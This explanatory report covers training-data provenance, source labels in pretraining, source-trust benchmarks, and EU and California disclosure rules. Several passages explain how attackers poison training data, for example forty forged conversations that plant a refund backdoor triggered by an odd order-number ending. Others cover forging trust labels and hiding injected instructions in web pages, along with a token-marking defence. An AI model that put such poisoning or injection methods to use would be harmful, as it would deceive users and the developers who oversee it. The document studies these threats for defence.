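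Suppose a good detector catches 95% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Suppose also that a quarter of the 2.1 billion pages in Common Crawl's June release are model-written. If the firm ran it on the whole release, the detector would correctly flag about 499 million pages, wrongly flag 16 million and miss 26 million. That is accurate enough to estimate or reduce the synthetic share of the snapshot, but not to certify any single page as human. A patient attacker could also rewrite a page until it passed.

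A text's origin is harder to identify when both a person and a model have worked on it, as when a person edits a model's draft or a curation pipeline has a model rewrite a person's page. Some developers add a watermark to their models' text, a statistical pattern in word choice that their own software can recognise, but paraphrasing weakens it and other developers' models may not add one.

A detector that correctly flags the firm's dialogues as model-written still doesn't identify the model that wrote them or the base model it came from, the two facts that matter most for subliminal learning. The firm has that information only because someone recorded it when the dialogues were made.

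## Training models to use source labels

People and filters can use source labels to decide which text a model sees, and a developer can also show the labels to the model itself. During training, labels could help the model learn which texts belong together or which sources to believe. Once the model is in use, they could help it weigh the documents it reads before answering.

The appliance firm might put a label such as "manufacturer's manual" or "public web page" in front of each training document and each document the finished model looks up. The firm has only indirect control over what the model learns from these labels.

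### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used each document's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, as its label. Nearly every web document already has this label. They put the domain before the document's text and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

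That last stage made a large difference. A model with 1.6 billion parameters that had always seen addresses during training averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when it had to do without them. An ordinary model scored 55.7%, and one that trained without addresses at the end scored 56.7%. The researchers compared the method with ordinary training at four sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary training | With addresses | Gain in points |
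|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5% | 51.7% | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7% | 56.7% | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2% | 59.8% | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8% | 58.4% | 0.6 |

The 1.6-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% after 160 billion tokens with addresses and 240 billion without them, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The effect varied between tests, from a gain of 5.2 points on one set of science questions to a loss of 1.6 points on questions about social situations. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the role of chance, they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. Whole runs would probably vary more, so the gain for the smallest model may be noise.

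They then replaced every address with a random string, using one string per site. The average score was again 56.7%. The labels therefore only needed to show which documents came from the same site, not whether that site was an encyclopedia or a newspaper. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%, and address endings alone, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the better test scores. The model may learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents, or it may just organise what it learns more clearly, without judging any group's quality. They did not establish which explanation is right, so better scores are not evidence that a model trusts good sources more.

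The meaning of an address can still matter when someone uses the model. The model answered 54.7% of a set of commonsense questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of each question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's free writing much less toxic. It also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model's writing, but by less. Training with addresses gave the model different ways of writing for different sources, and anyone who writes the prompt can choose among them.

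### Short prompts without labels

When a label gives a document's type, a model has less need to infer it from the text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that this can do harm. They trained small models on sentences from artificial grammars, where they knew exactly what each label meant. Generating a sentence took five steps, each using one of two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The labels identified the rules used.

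During training, half of the sentences had labels and the other half had blanks where the labels would be. The researchers then gave each model the unlabeled beginning of a sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

| Tokens given | Trained without labels | Trained with labels for three steps | Trained with labels for all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
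| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. The researchers also tried to identify the rules in use from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, they did little better than chance for these models but often succeeded for the model trained without labels. With longer openings, the difference largely disappeared, and labels for three steps improved results by a few points.

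These results are compatible with Gao's. In the main tests by Gao and colleagues, five worked examples came before each question, which gave the model plenty of text for inferring the kind of document. Higuchi and colleagues also left out a final training stage without labels, which might have repaired some of the damage. Artificial grammars are far simpler than English, so a real model is unlikely to drop from 81% to zero. But the appliance firm's customers often type only a few words, such as "E4 error dishwasher", so the firm would have to test its model on short questions as well as long ones.

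### Learning which tags to believe

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024, first released in 2023) tested whether a model trusts some sources more than others, which neither of the later experiments did. It gave a model two made-up sources, one always right and one always wrong, and left it to learn which was which.

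They took 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random aliases. The experiment then had two stages:

1. The model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living (queen). It also trained on separate statements of who each alias was, such as that xyz was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were random strings of six characters. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
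2. The model trained on statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. All of the new statements were true, and nothing except the tags distinguished the two groups.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the statement had carried the first tag, so it had learned more from the source that had been right before. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference between them in the first stage.

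Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and graph them over 20 repetitions with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. On that question, however, statements with a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage, did even better than statements with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, and it suggests that "trust" probably overstates what the model learned.

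Part of the mechanism may lie in how one training step affects other answers. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient for a statement, meaning the direction in which changing the weights would raise the model's error on it fastest, and *g*ₐ the gradient for a related question and answer. In the simplest form of training, a small step of size η on the statement changes the error on the question by about

−η (*g*ₛ · *g*ₐ)

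so learning the statement helps with the question if the two gradients point in similar directions. After the first stage, gradients for statements with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for the matching questions, although the model had not yet trained on any of these statements. What causes the alignment is still unclear.

In another variation, the reliable tag was sometimes wrong, and the unreliable tag was right as often as the reliable one was wrong. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and went by whether a statement agreed with the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that tag's false statements more strongly than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false statements.

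All of this happened with toy data, and the researchers list real training data as a next step.

### Whether models act on what they know about sources

Ordinary models are pretrained without systematic source labels, but their training data contains a great deal of information about newspapers, encyclopedias and forums. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models use this information. For the test, a model wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven kinds of source, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. Each document came with a matching web address or, for the unattributed texts, the word "unknown". Because the subjects were invented, the tested models could not have learned the answers in training.

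The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should decline to answer. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document give different figures. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that only the untrustworthy document mentions. The instructions always warned the models to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives error rates for cases where the untrustworthy document was an unattributed text and the trustworthy one, if there was one, was an encyclopedia.

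| Model | Bad source only | Conflicting sources | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

All of the models could correctly name the better source when asked, but they often failed to act on this. Gemini's reasoning identified a fan-fiction story as not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that bigger models in the same family did not reliably do better, but models that reason at length before answering generally did. One exception in the table is o3, which made twice as many errors in its summaries as GPT-4o.

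Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages are out of date. The test is also strict, since it counts any answer to the first task as an error. The second task may have been too easy because it used styles as different as an encyclopedia's and a fan-fiction writer's. Gemini's error rate was 24.0% on 150 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, compared with an average of 9.3% on the invented documents.

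Ahdritz and Kleiman cite Gao's work and suggest pretraining with source information as a possible remedy. This is still a conjecture, because a chatbot's behavior comes largely from post-training, and Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with it.

Newer work has found models relying too heavily on the source. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave vision-language models (which take images as well as text) screenshots of news articles, changing only the outlet's name at the top of the page. When asked whether the source was credible, their main model gave "yes" a probability, relative to "no", of about 99.8% for The New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of the eight outlets largely matched professional ratings, though it placed the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror and the raters did the reverse.

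Recognising good newspapers is part of the model's job, but it also called an article full of warning signs credible when a respected outlet's name appeared above it. The name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content, partly because the question was about the source and not the article's claims. Liao and Cao also describe a study of twelve language models by Khan and colleagues, in which preferences for certain sources persisted despite explicit instructions to ignore them.

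### When a label changes the verdict

A developer who attaches reliability labels to documents needs to know which parts of an answer the labels affect. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a test for this called TrustSwap. A model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a label such as "high" or "low" trust. The model says whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, states its confidence, and says whether it needs to search for more evidence. The test then swaps the high and low labels and changes nothing else.

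Su and colleagues say that the evidence should decide the verdict, and that labels should affect only the model's confidence and its tendency to search. Across 1,584 claims, confidence and searching nearly always moved in the intended direction, but the verdicts changed too. The table gives the share of confident verdicts that changed on the main set of claims. A verdict counts as confident if the model was at least 70% sure before or after the label swap.

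| Model | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 8.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 15.0% |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model | 20.3% |

On other claims and with other instructions, the Qwen3 models ranged from 4% to 23%, and Veri-R1 reached 50%. In one case, raising the label on a Facebook post changed the model's verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with 95% confidence both times. The second verdict was correct, but the model had no new evidence for it.

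A sensible fact-checker would arguably answer "insufficient" if every source were unreliable. Most of the changed verdicts were of this kind, and Su and colleagues accept that some developers may want them. Switches between "supports" and "refutes", which made up 13% to 40% of the changes, are harder to defend. In the trained 4-billion-parameter model, about three-quarters of these switches occurred where every "high" label had become "low". The evidence had not changed, and Su and colleagues argue that no weighing of it by reliability explains such a reversal. Their argument is weaker where a source labelled "medium" was also present, because the swap would leave that source more trusted than those previously labelled "high".

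Results were worse when the prompt stated the rule. The rate of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the model answered "insufficient" more often. The same prompt also advised the model not to commit itself on low-trust evidence alone, so the comparisons did not isolate the effect of the rule.

One proposed remedy is to train the model on every claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and to reward the same verdict both times. In the smaller model, this lowered the rate of verdict changes from 8.9% to 7.8% on the main claims, without reducing accuracy or the useful changes in confidence. It helped in four of six settings. The gain came entirely from fewer switches to or from "insufficient", while reversals stayed as common as before. In the larger model, the rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from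 chance. That training was short, with 311 claims, and the correct verdict for every training claim with a low-trust source was "refutes". Longer training on better-balanced claims might help more.

The SMeL Test and TrustSwap reward partly opposite behaviour. When an encyclopedia and a conspiracy text disagree about a budget, the SMeL Test rewards a model for using the source to decide between them. Under TrustSwap, the model would fail if swapping the two labels changed its answer. When a text gives only a bare figure, its source may be the only evidence, and a model that ignored it would be guessing. A repair guide that shows its measurements can be judged on those measurements. Before the appliance firm could train a model to treat labels well, it would have to decide which of its questions depend on the source and which can be answered from the evidence in the text.

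### What a forger gains

The more a model relies on a label, the more an attacker gains by forging it. Suppose the firm's model repeats a claim 80% of the time if it is labeled "checked by staff" and 20% of the time if it is not. An attacker who can forge the label raises the chance that the model repeats a false claim from 20% to 80%. If the model cannot judge the claim from its content, the label gives claims in honest documents the same increase of 60 percentage points.

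Scores computed outside the model have the same weakness. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) acknowledge in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that misleading text would escape their system's penalty if an attacker gave it a high-reliability label.

A label can be very easy to forge if it is ordinary text. Gao's addresses are words at the start of a document, and the model reacted to invented ones too. A web page could begin with a line giving Wikipedia's address, and a model trained this way might treat what follows as an encyclopedia article. The firm can strip such lines out, but it has to recognise every form they might take.

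Signing the labels would stop that trick, though someone with a hijacked account could still obtain a valid signature. An attacker may not even need to forge a label, because a comment posted under an article in the repair magazine is labeled with the magazine's address. Someone could also publish accurate manuals for years and then add false ones, much as the model in Krasheninnikov's experiment learned to rely on the reliable tag before it saw the new statements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could also learn to rely on the wrong sources by accident, from widespread false beliefs that agree with one another.

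Of the 100,000 conversations in the broker's archive, 99,960 are genuine, so a tag reading "from the broker" would be right 99.96% of the time. The model in that experiment favored the tag over the truth when the tag was right only 95% of the time. If the result carries over to real training data, the tag would make the model learn more from the forty forged conversations.

### Marking every token with its origin

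Keeping labels out of the text stops an attacker from typing one. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) does this with Provenance-Aware Transformers. They are designed to stop indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. An ordinary language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as one stream of tokens, so it has only the wording to go on when determining which parts to obey.

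In the new design, the application that runs the model gives every token one of four marks:

- 0 for the operator's instructions
- 1 for the model's own earlier output
- 2 for the user's input and other permitted content
- 3 for untrusted material from outside

The model receives the marks as numbers alongside the tokens. If a page contains the words "these are the operator's instructions", each of those words still has mark 3.

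The marks then affect attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much each token should draw on each earlier one. For tokens *i* and *j* with marks *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the score becomes

*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)/√*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The usual first part depends on the tokens' content, which the model represents as lists of *d* numbers, *q* and *k*. The second part, *B*, depends only on the marks. It starts at zero for most pairs and at a large negative number, −δ, where the model's own output or the user's input would draw on untrusted material. Training then adjusts it. Because the model exponentiates scores to turn them into weights, subtracting δ divides an untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, by *e*^δ, or about 22,000 if δ is 10. A second component adds the mark to each token's initial representation.

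Zhang and colleagues added these parts to four existing models. They fine-tuned the models on about 105,000 general examples to restore ordinary ability, then on about 60,000 examples that trained them to ignore marked instructions. On three test sets unlike the training data, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.03% of cases in the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in at most 0.05% in a much smaller one. Without a defence, the rates for the larger models ranged from 11% to 84%. The same fine-tuning without marks also greatly reduced these rates, but Mistral-7B still followed 17.8% of the injected instructions in one test set.

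Most of the protection came from the attention term. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished Llama model, between 68% and 90% of the attacks in those sets succeeded, more than in the original model. They also tried attacks optimised with full access to the model's weights. The success rate of one such method fell from 50.7% to 1.4%.

The results look better than a real application could expect because of how the researchers placed the marks. In their main dataset, they inserted each malicious instruction into a document marked as permitted, and gave mark 3 to the instruction alone. An application that could do that would already have located the attack and could delete it. In practice, an application can detect only that a page came from outside, so it would mark the whole page.

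The model would then lose the useful parts of the page too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate text with mark 3 is suppressed just like an attack, and suggest that developers define more classes. If the appliance firm gave mark 3 to the repair magazine's pages, its model could hardly use their advice on a blocked pump. Mark 2 would let a stranger's comment instruct the model again. So the firm would again have to label the article and the comments separately.

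To measure how the training affected general ability, a judge model compared the new and original models' answers to 805 ordinary requests, which would not reveal this loss. A score of 50% means that the judge rated the two models' answers equally good overall. Llama scored 48.8%, Qwen 60.9% and Mistral 42.7%.

The marks also protect a model only while it is in use, and don't clean its training data. Suppose the firm adds them to a model that has already learned the backdoor from the forty forged conversations, and a customer types an order number with the odd ending. The number is user input, so it gets mark 2, and the model gives it full attention and grants the refund. This can happen without any untrusted document because the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights.

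Zhang and colleagues have not tried building the same components into a model from the start of pretraining, but they point out that developers could. Even then, someone would have to decide which mark to give each training document, and the forged conversations would get the same mark as the rest of the broker's archive.

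## What governments, standards bodies and developers require

Governments have mostly given advice on securing training data, and this advice deals directly with data poisoning. The main binding rules on disclosing where the data came from, in the European Union and California, require developers to publish a description of it. Those rules mainly help people find out whether a developer used their work or personal details.

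### The 2025 joint guidance

NSA and its partners issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track the data's provenance.
2. Check hashes when storing or moving data.
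3. Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on devices with certified encryption.
8. Protect privacy, for instance by masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

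Only the first practice involves judging where data came from. Most of the others protect data that the appliance firm has already accepted.

The agencies want organisations to record changes in a signed, append-only database. Before each training run, the firm would check the database's certificate. If the check failed, the firm would abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. This could catch an intruder who had rewritten the product manuals, but it would miss the forty forged conversations because they were already in the archive when it arrived.

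Every lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, would become a new entry with a note of what changed. A pipeline like Olmo 3's could have to keep several versions of billions of documents. The agencies recommend append-only storage only where feasible, and accept that organisations may need to delete old material.

They also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certification that a supplier's data or model contains no *known* compromised data. The broker could honestly sign such a certification if its managers had never discovered the forgeries. Publishers of web-scale datasets would certify, as far as they are able, that a release contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. For a collection of billions of web pages, the certificate could describe only the publisher's efforts to check it.

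The agencies call decisions about which web domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", and suggest relying on agreement between many sites instead. They describe filtering out bad data as "a best-effort endeavor", because research has not yet produced methods precise enough to prescribe. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data to avoid it until some trust infrastructure exists. Under that advice, the appliance firm would have to give up its web snapshot, which makes up nearly all of its pretraining data.

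The May 2025 text (version 1.0) predates the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The agencies suggest countering inaccurate information by adding enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. That may dilute ordinary mistakes, but the experiments suggest it would do little against a backdoor. The agencies also consider an abrupt change in a model's performance a more likely sign of attack than a gradual one, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

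### The European Union's public summaries

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty also covers free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form providers must use. Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary by the day they reach the market, and older models need one by 2 August 2027. Providers who keep training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

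The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The required detail depends on the kind of source:

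| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
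| Data from users | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the provider's public data of the same kind. A provider with 6 trillion tokens of public text could therefore use a dataset of 180 billion tokens without naming it. Providers report their total amount of text only by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

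If the firm offered its model in the EU as a general-purpose model, it would name Common Crawl and give a link, but would not have to list any domains, because someone else had crawled the pages. If its deal with the broker was not public, the archive could appear as "customer-service conversations in English". The entry for the dialogues would name the model that wrote them. This is the most useful of the three entries for safety, because the risk of subliminal learning depends heavily on which model that was. The template does not require the firm to disclose what instructions the model received. It also excludes models used to "clean or enrich" data, which may leave out some of the rewriting done during curation.

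The Commission says the summaries should help rightsholders enforce copyright, help people exercise their data-protection rights, help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data was, and support research and competition. The research purpose comes closest to safety because it covers risks and harms associated with the data, but the Commission does not mention poisoning or backdoors in any of the purposes. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

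Other parts of the AI Act deal more directly with safety. Providers must keep technical documentation of where their data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they detect unsuitable sources. They give this to the AI Office on request instead of publishing it, and most open-source models are exempt. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will also have to be protected against data poisoning where appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

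### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in the state, or substantially modifies one, if the release dates from 2022 or later. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its own website. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the law's twelve topics, which come down to these:

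- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- what the data contributes to the system, what kinds there are, and roughly how many data points
- whether it includes copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it and first used it, and whether the system's development involved synthetic data

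The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but applies to companies of any size, so the appliance firm would have to comply if Californians could use its support model. It would have to identify its sources in general terms and state that it used synthetic data, but it would not have to name the model that wrote the dialogues.

The law sets no penalties of its own. It would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and California's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applied. Lawfare expects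 the decision to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

The stated aim of California's training data disclosure law is to inform consumers. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, wanted people to be able to "compare competing systems and services" (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). The state's attorney general made much the same argument on appeal (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

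Some of the law's supporters come closer to a safety argument. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief from researchers and two advocacy groups, who warn that leaving data undisclosed can hide illegal material and benchmark contamination. Contamination means that test questions were in the training data, which can make a model look more capable, or safer, than it is. This is a good reason to want detailed records, since a summary such as "publicly available internet data" would not show whether the training data included a particular safety test.

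Safety researchers tend to ask more for control over what goes into training data than for descriptions of it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for shared filters to keep weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material out of training data. For models whose weights anyone can download, it rates careful data curation as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. In the EU template, providers describe how they remove illegal content, but neither the template nor AB 2013 sets a standard for filtering.

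### Provenance fields for datasets

Companies that trade data need more detail than a public summary provides. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies from several industries, published version 1.0 of its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. They define metadata that travels with a dataset, in three groups:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Source | Version of the standards, dataset title, identifier and location of the metadata, issuer, description |
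| Provenance | Metadata for any source datasets, original source if different from the issuer, geography of origin, issue date, date of the previous version, dates when the data was generated, method of generation, format |
| Use | Confidentiality, location of consent documents, privacy technologies applied, where the data may be processed, where it may be stored, licence, intended use, presence of proprietary material |

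The two location fields record what is permitted. If the broker entered "European Union only" for storage, the firm would know that it must not cache a copy elsewhere. It would not learn from the field where the archive had been until then, or who could write to the server. Those facts matter more for poisoning, and the firm would have to get them from custody records.

The field for source datasets lets a buyer trace data back through earlier suppliers. The field for the previous version's date helps with a data series, and a change in the issuer field would alert the firm when the archive changed hands. But these fields describe whole datasets, so the forty forged conversations would share the archive's issuer, dates and licence with the other 99,960. The field for the method of generation would probably be wrong for the forged conversations, and nothing in the metadata would reveal the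 error.

In 2025 OASIS, which develops open technical standards, set up a committee to turn the alliance's work into a broader standard. Common field names make records easier for software to read and compare, but suppliers can still enter false information.

### What developers disclose in practice

In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning and showed how easily even basic metadata gets lost. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong, often because they were more permissive than the dataset's author had intended. The team reduced the share without a known licence to about 30% by tracing datasets back to their original papers and pages. Much of the missing information therefore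 existed but had not been kept with the data. The audit concerned permission to use the data, so it provides little evidence of how many datasets were poisoned.

Developers of leading models often have the information but don't disclose it. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute this to economic and proprietary concerns. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, found training data to be among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The index attributes the differences mostly to how much each company prioritises transparency. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal.

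The EU's rules had little visible effect at first. In December 2025 Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece, complained that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. By August 2026 many more summaries had appeared. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, and the lab's list later grew to 44. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, judged that another 20 models should have had one. It found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

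The lab graded 38 of the summaries with a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Most received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The grades depend on the lab's own reading of the law, and the AI Office may read it more leniently. The omissions are easier to verify:

- No provider listed the domains it had crawled.
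- Most named Common Crawl without saying which release they had used, though the pages differ from one release to the next.
- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which leaves website owners unable to block them.

The documents were often vague. Anthropic stated that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. A reader could not check either statement. Google covered a whole family of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often showed differences between related models. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page instead of with its model documentation.

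The disclosures for California are no more specific. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's document also names only broad groups.

Nobody could use these documents to trace a poisoned record. Ettinger and colleagues' account of Olmo 3 gives document counts for every filtering step, which shows how much more a developer can publish. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which members of the same research team wrote for Tech Policy Press in March 2026, also found open-source developers more transparent than the large companies. The summaries are also hard to find because, as Maynard points out in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, nobody keeps an official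 register of them.

### Objections and replies

Large companies can afford compliance staff, but small developers may not have any. The EU has made some allowances. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% of crawled domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, and anyone who modifies an existing model needs to describe only the data used for the modification. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says fines take the size of smaller firms into account. California makes no such concessions but requires less detail about crawling.

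Open-source developers lead in publishing summaries, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle, though developers who already release their data have less work to do. Size matters more for security checks. The appliance firm might fill in a form in a few days, but checking a web snapshot as the joint guidance recommends could cost more than the rest of the project. Requiring everyone to make such checks would favour the largest companies unless somebody published verified datasets for the others to share.

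Detailed provenance can reveal who wrote or edited a text. A log of every archived conversation might identify call-centre workers and customers, and someone who reported a dangerous appliance anonymously might not want a permanent record of it. An append-only database makes this worse because it is designed to keep every record, while people may have a legal right to have their data erased.

Public summaries avoid most of the problem by describing data in bulk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the template requires no personal information about users. Internal logs can use pseudonyms. To investigate the forgeries, the firm needs to know that forty conversations came from one account, but only the broker needs to know whose account it was. If the broker keeps the names in a separate table, it can delete a name without changing the log. The text of a conversation may still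 identify the speaker, even under a pseudonym.

xAI calls California's AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources. The argument has some merit, because choosing and mixing data is a large part of building a model. But according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge who refused the injunction found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". California's lawyers add that xAI has not identified any specific secret the law would make it publish. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from CAIDP, a group that supports the law.

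The EU template is meant to protect trade secrets, so it requires the least detail about licensed data and doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions of the mixture. A full public list of sources could also help attackers find lapsed domains worth buying. For safety purposes, developers could give detailed records to a regulator or auditor in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the auditor. The AI Act already provides for confidential disclosure of technical documentation.

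The joint guidance advises organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, to guard against poisoning, and to use data that represents all the relevant information on a topic, to avoid statistical bias. These recommendations can conflict, because the first may exclude sources needed for the second. For example, a volunteer-run repair forum in a minority language may have no named publisher, licence or signature, yet be the only source on how speakers of that language use an appliance.

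In a 2022 study, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a quality filter modelled on GPT-3's over American school newspapers and found that it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not correspond to how factual news sources were. Excluding less prestigious sources can therefore reduce the diversity of a model's training data without making the model more accurate.

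Supporters of labels can reply that a label does not have to lead to exclusion. The firm could mark the forum "unknown authors", limit how much any one account contributes, and pay someone who speaks the language to review a sample. The objection would still hold if the firm used the label only as an automatic filter.

A developer can complete every field in the required paperwork and still train on poisoned data. The archive with the forged conversations would meet the requirements of the broker's certificate, the EU's form and the alliance's metadata. The vague EU summaries suggest that companies may also learn to write documents that satisfy a checklist without giving readers useful information.

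Even so, other people can test a specific statement. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified the magazines it used for training. The plaintiffs pointed out that the list contained only nine issues over 17 years, and the judge called the idea that Meta had used no others "rather fanciful". If Meta had disclosed only that it used "magazines", the plaintiffs would have had no list to challenge.
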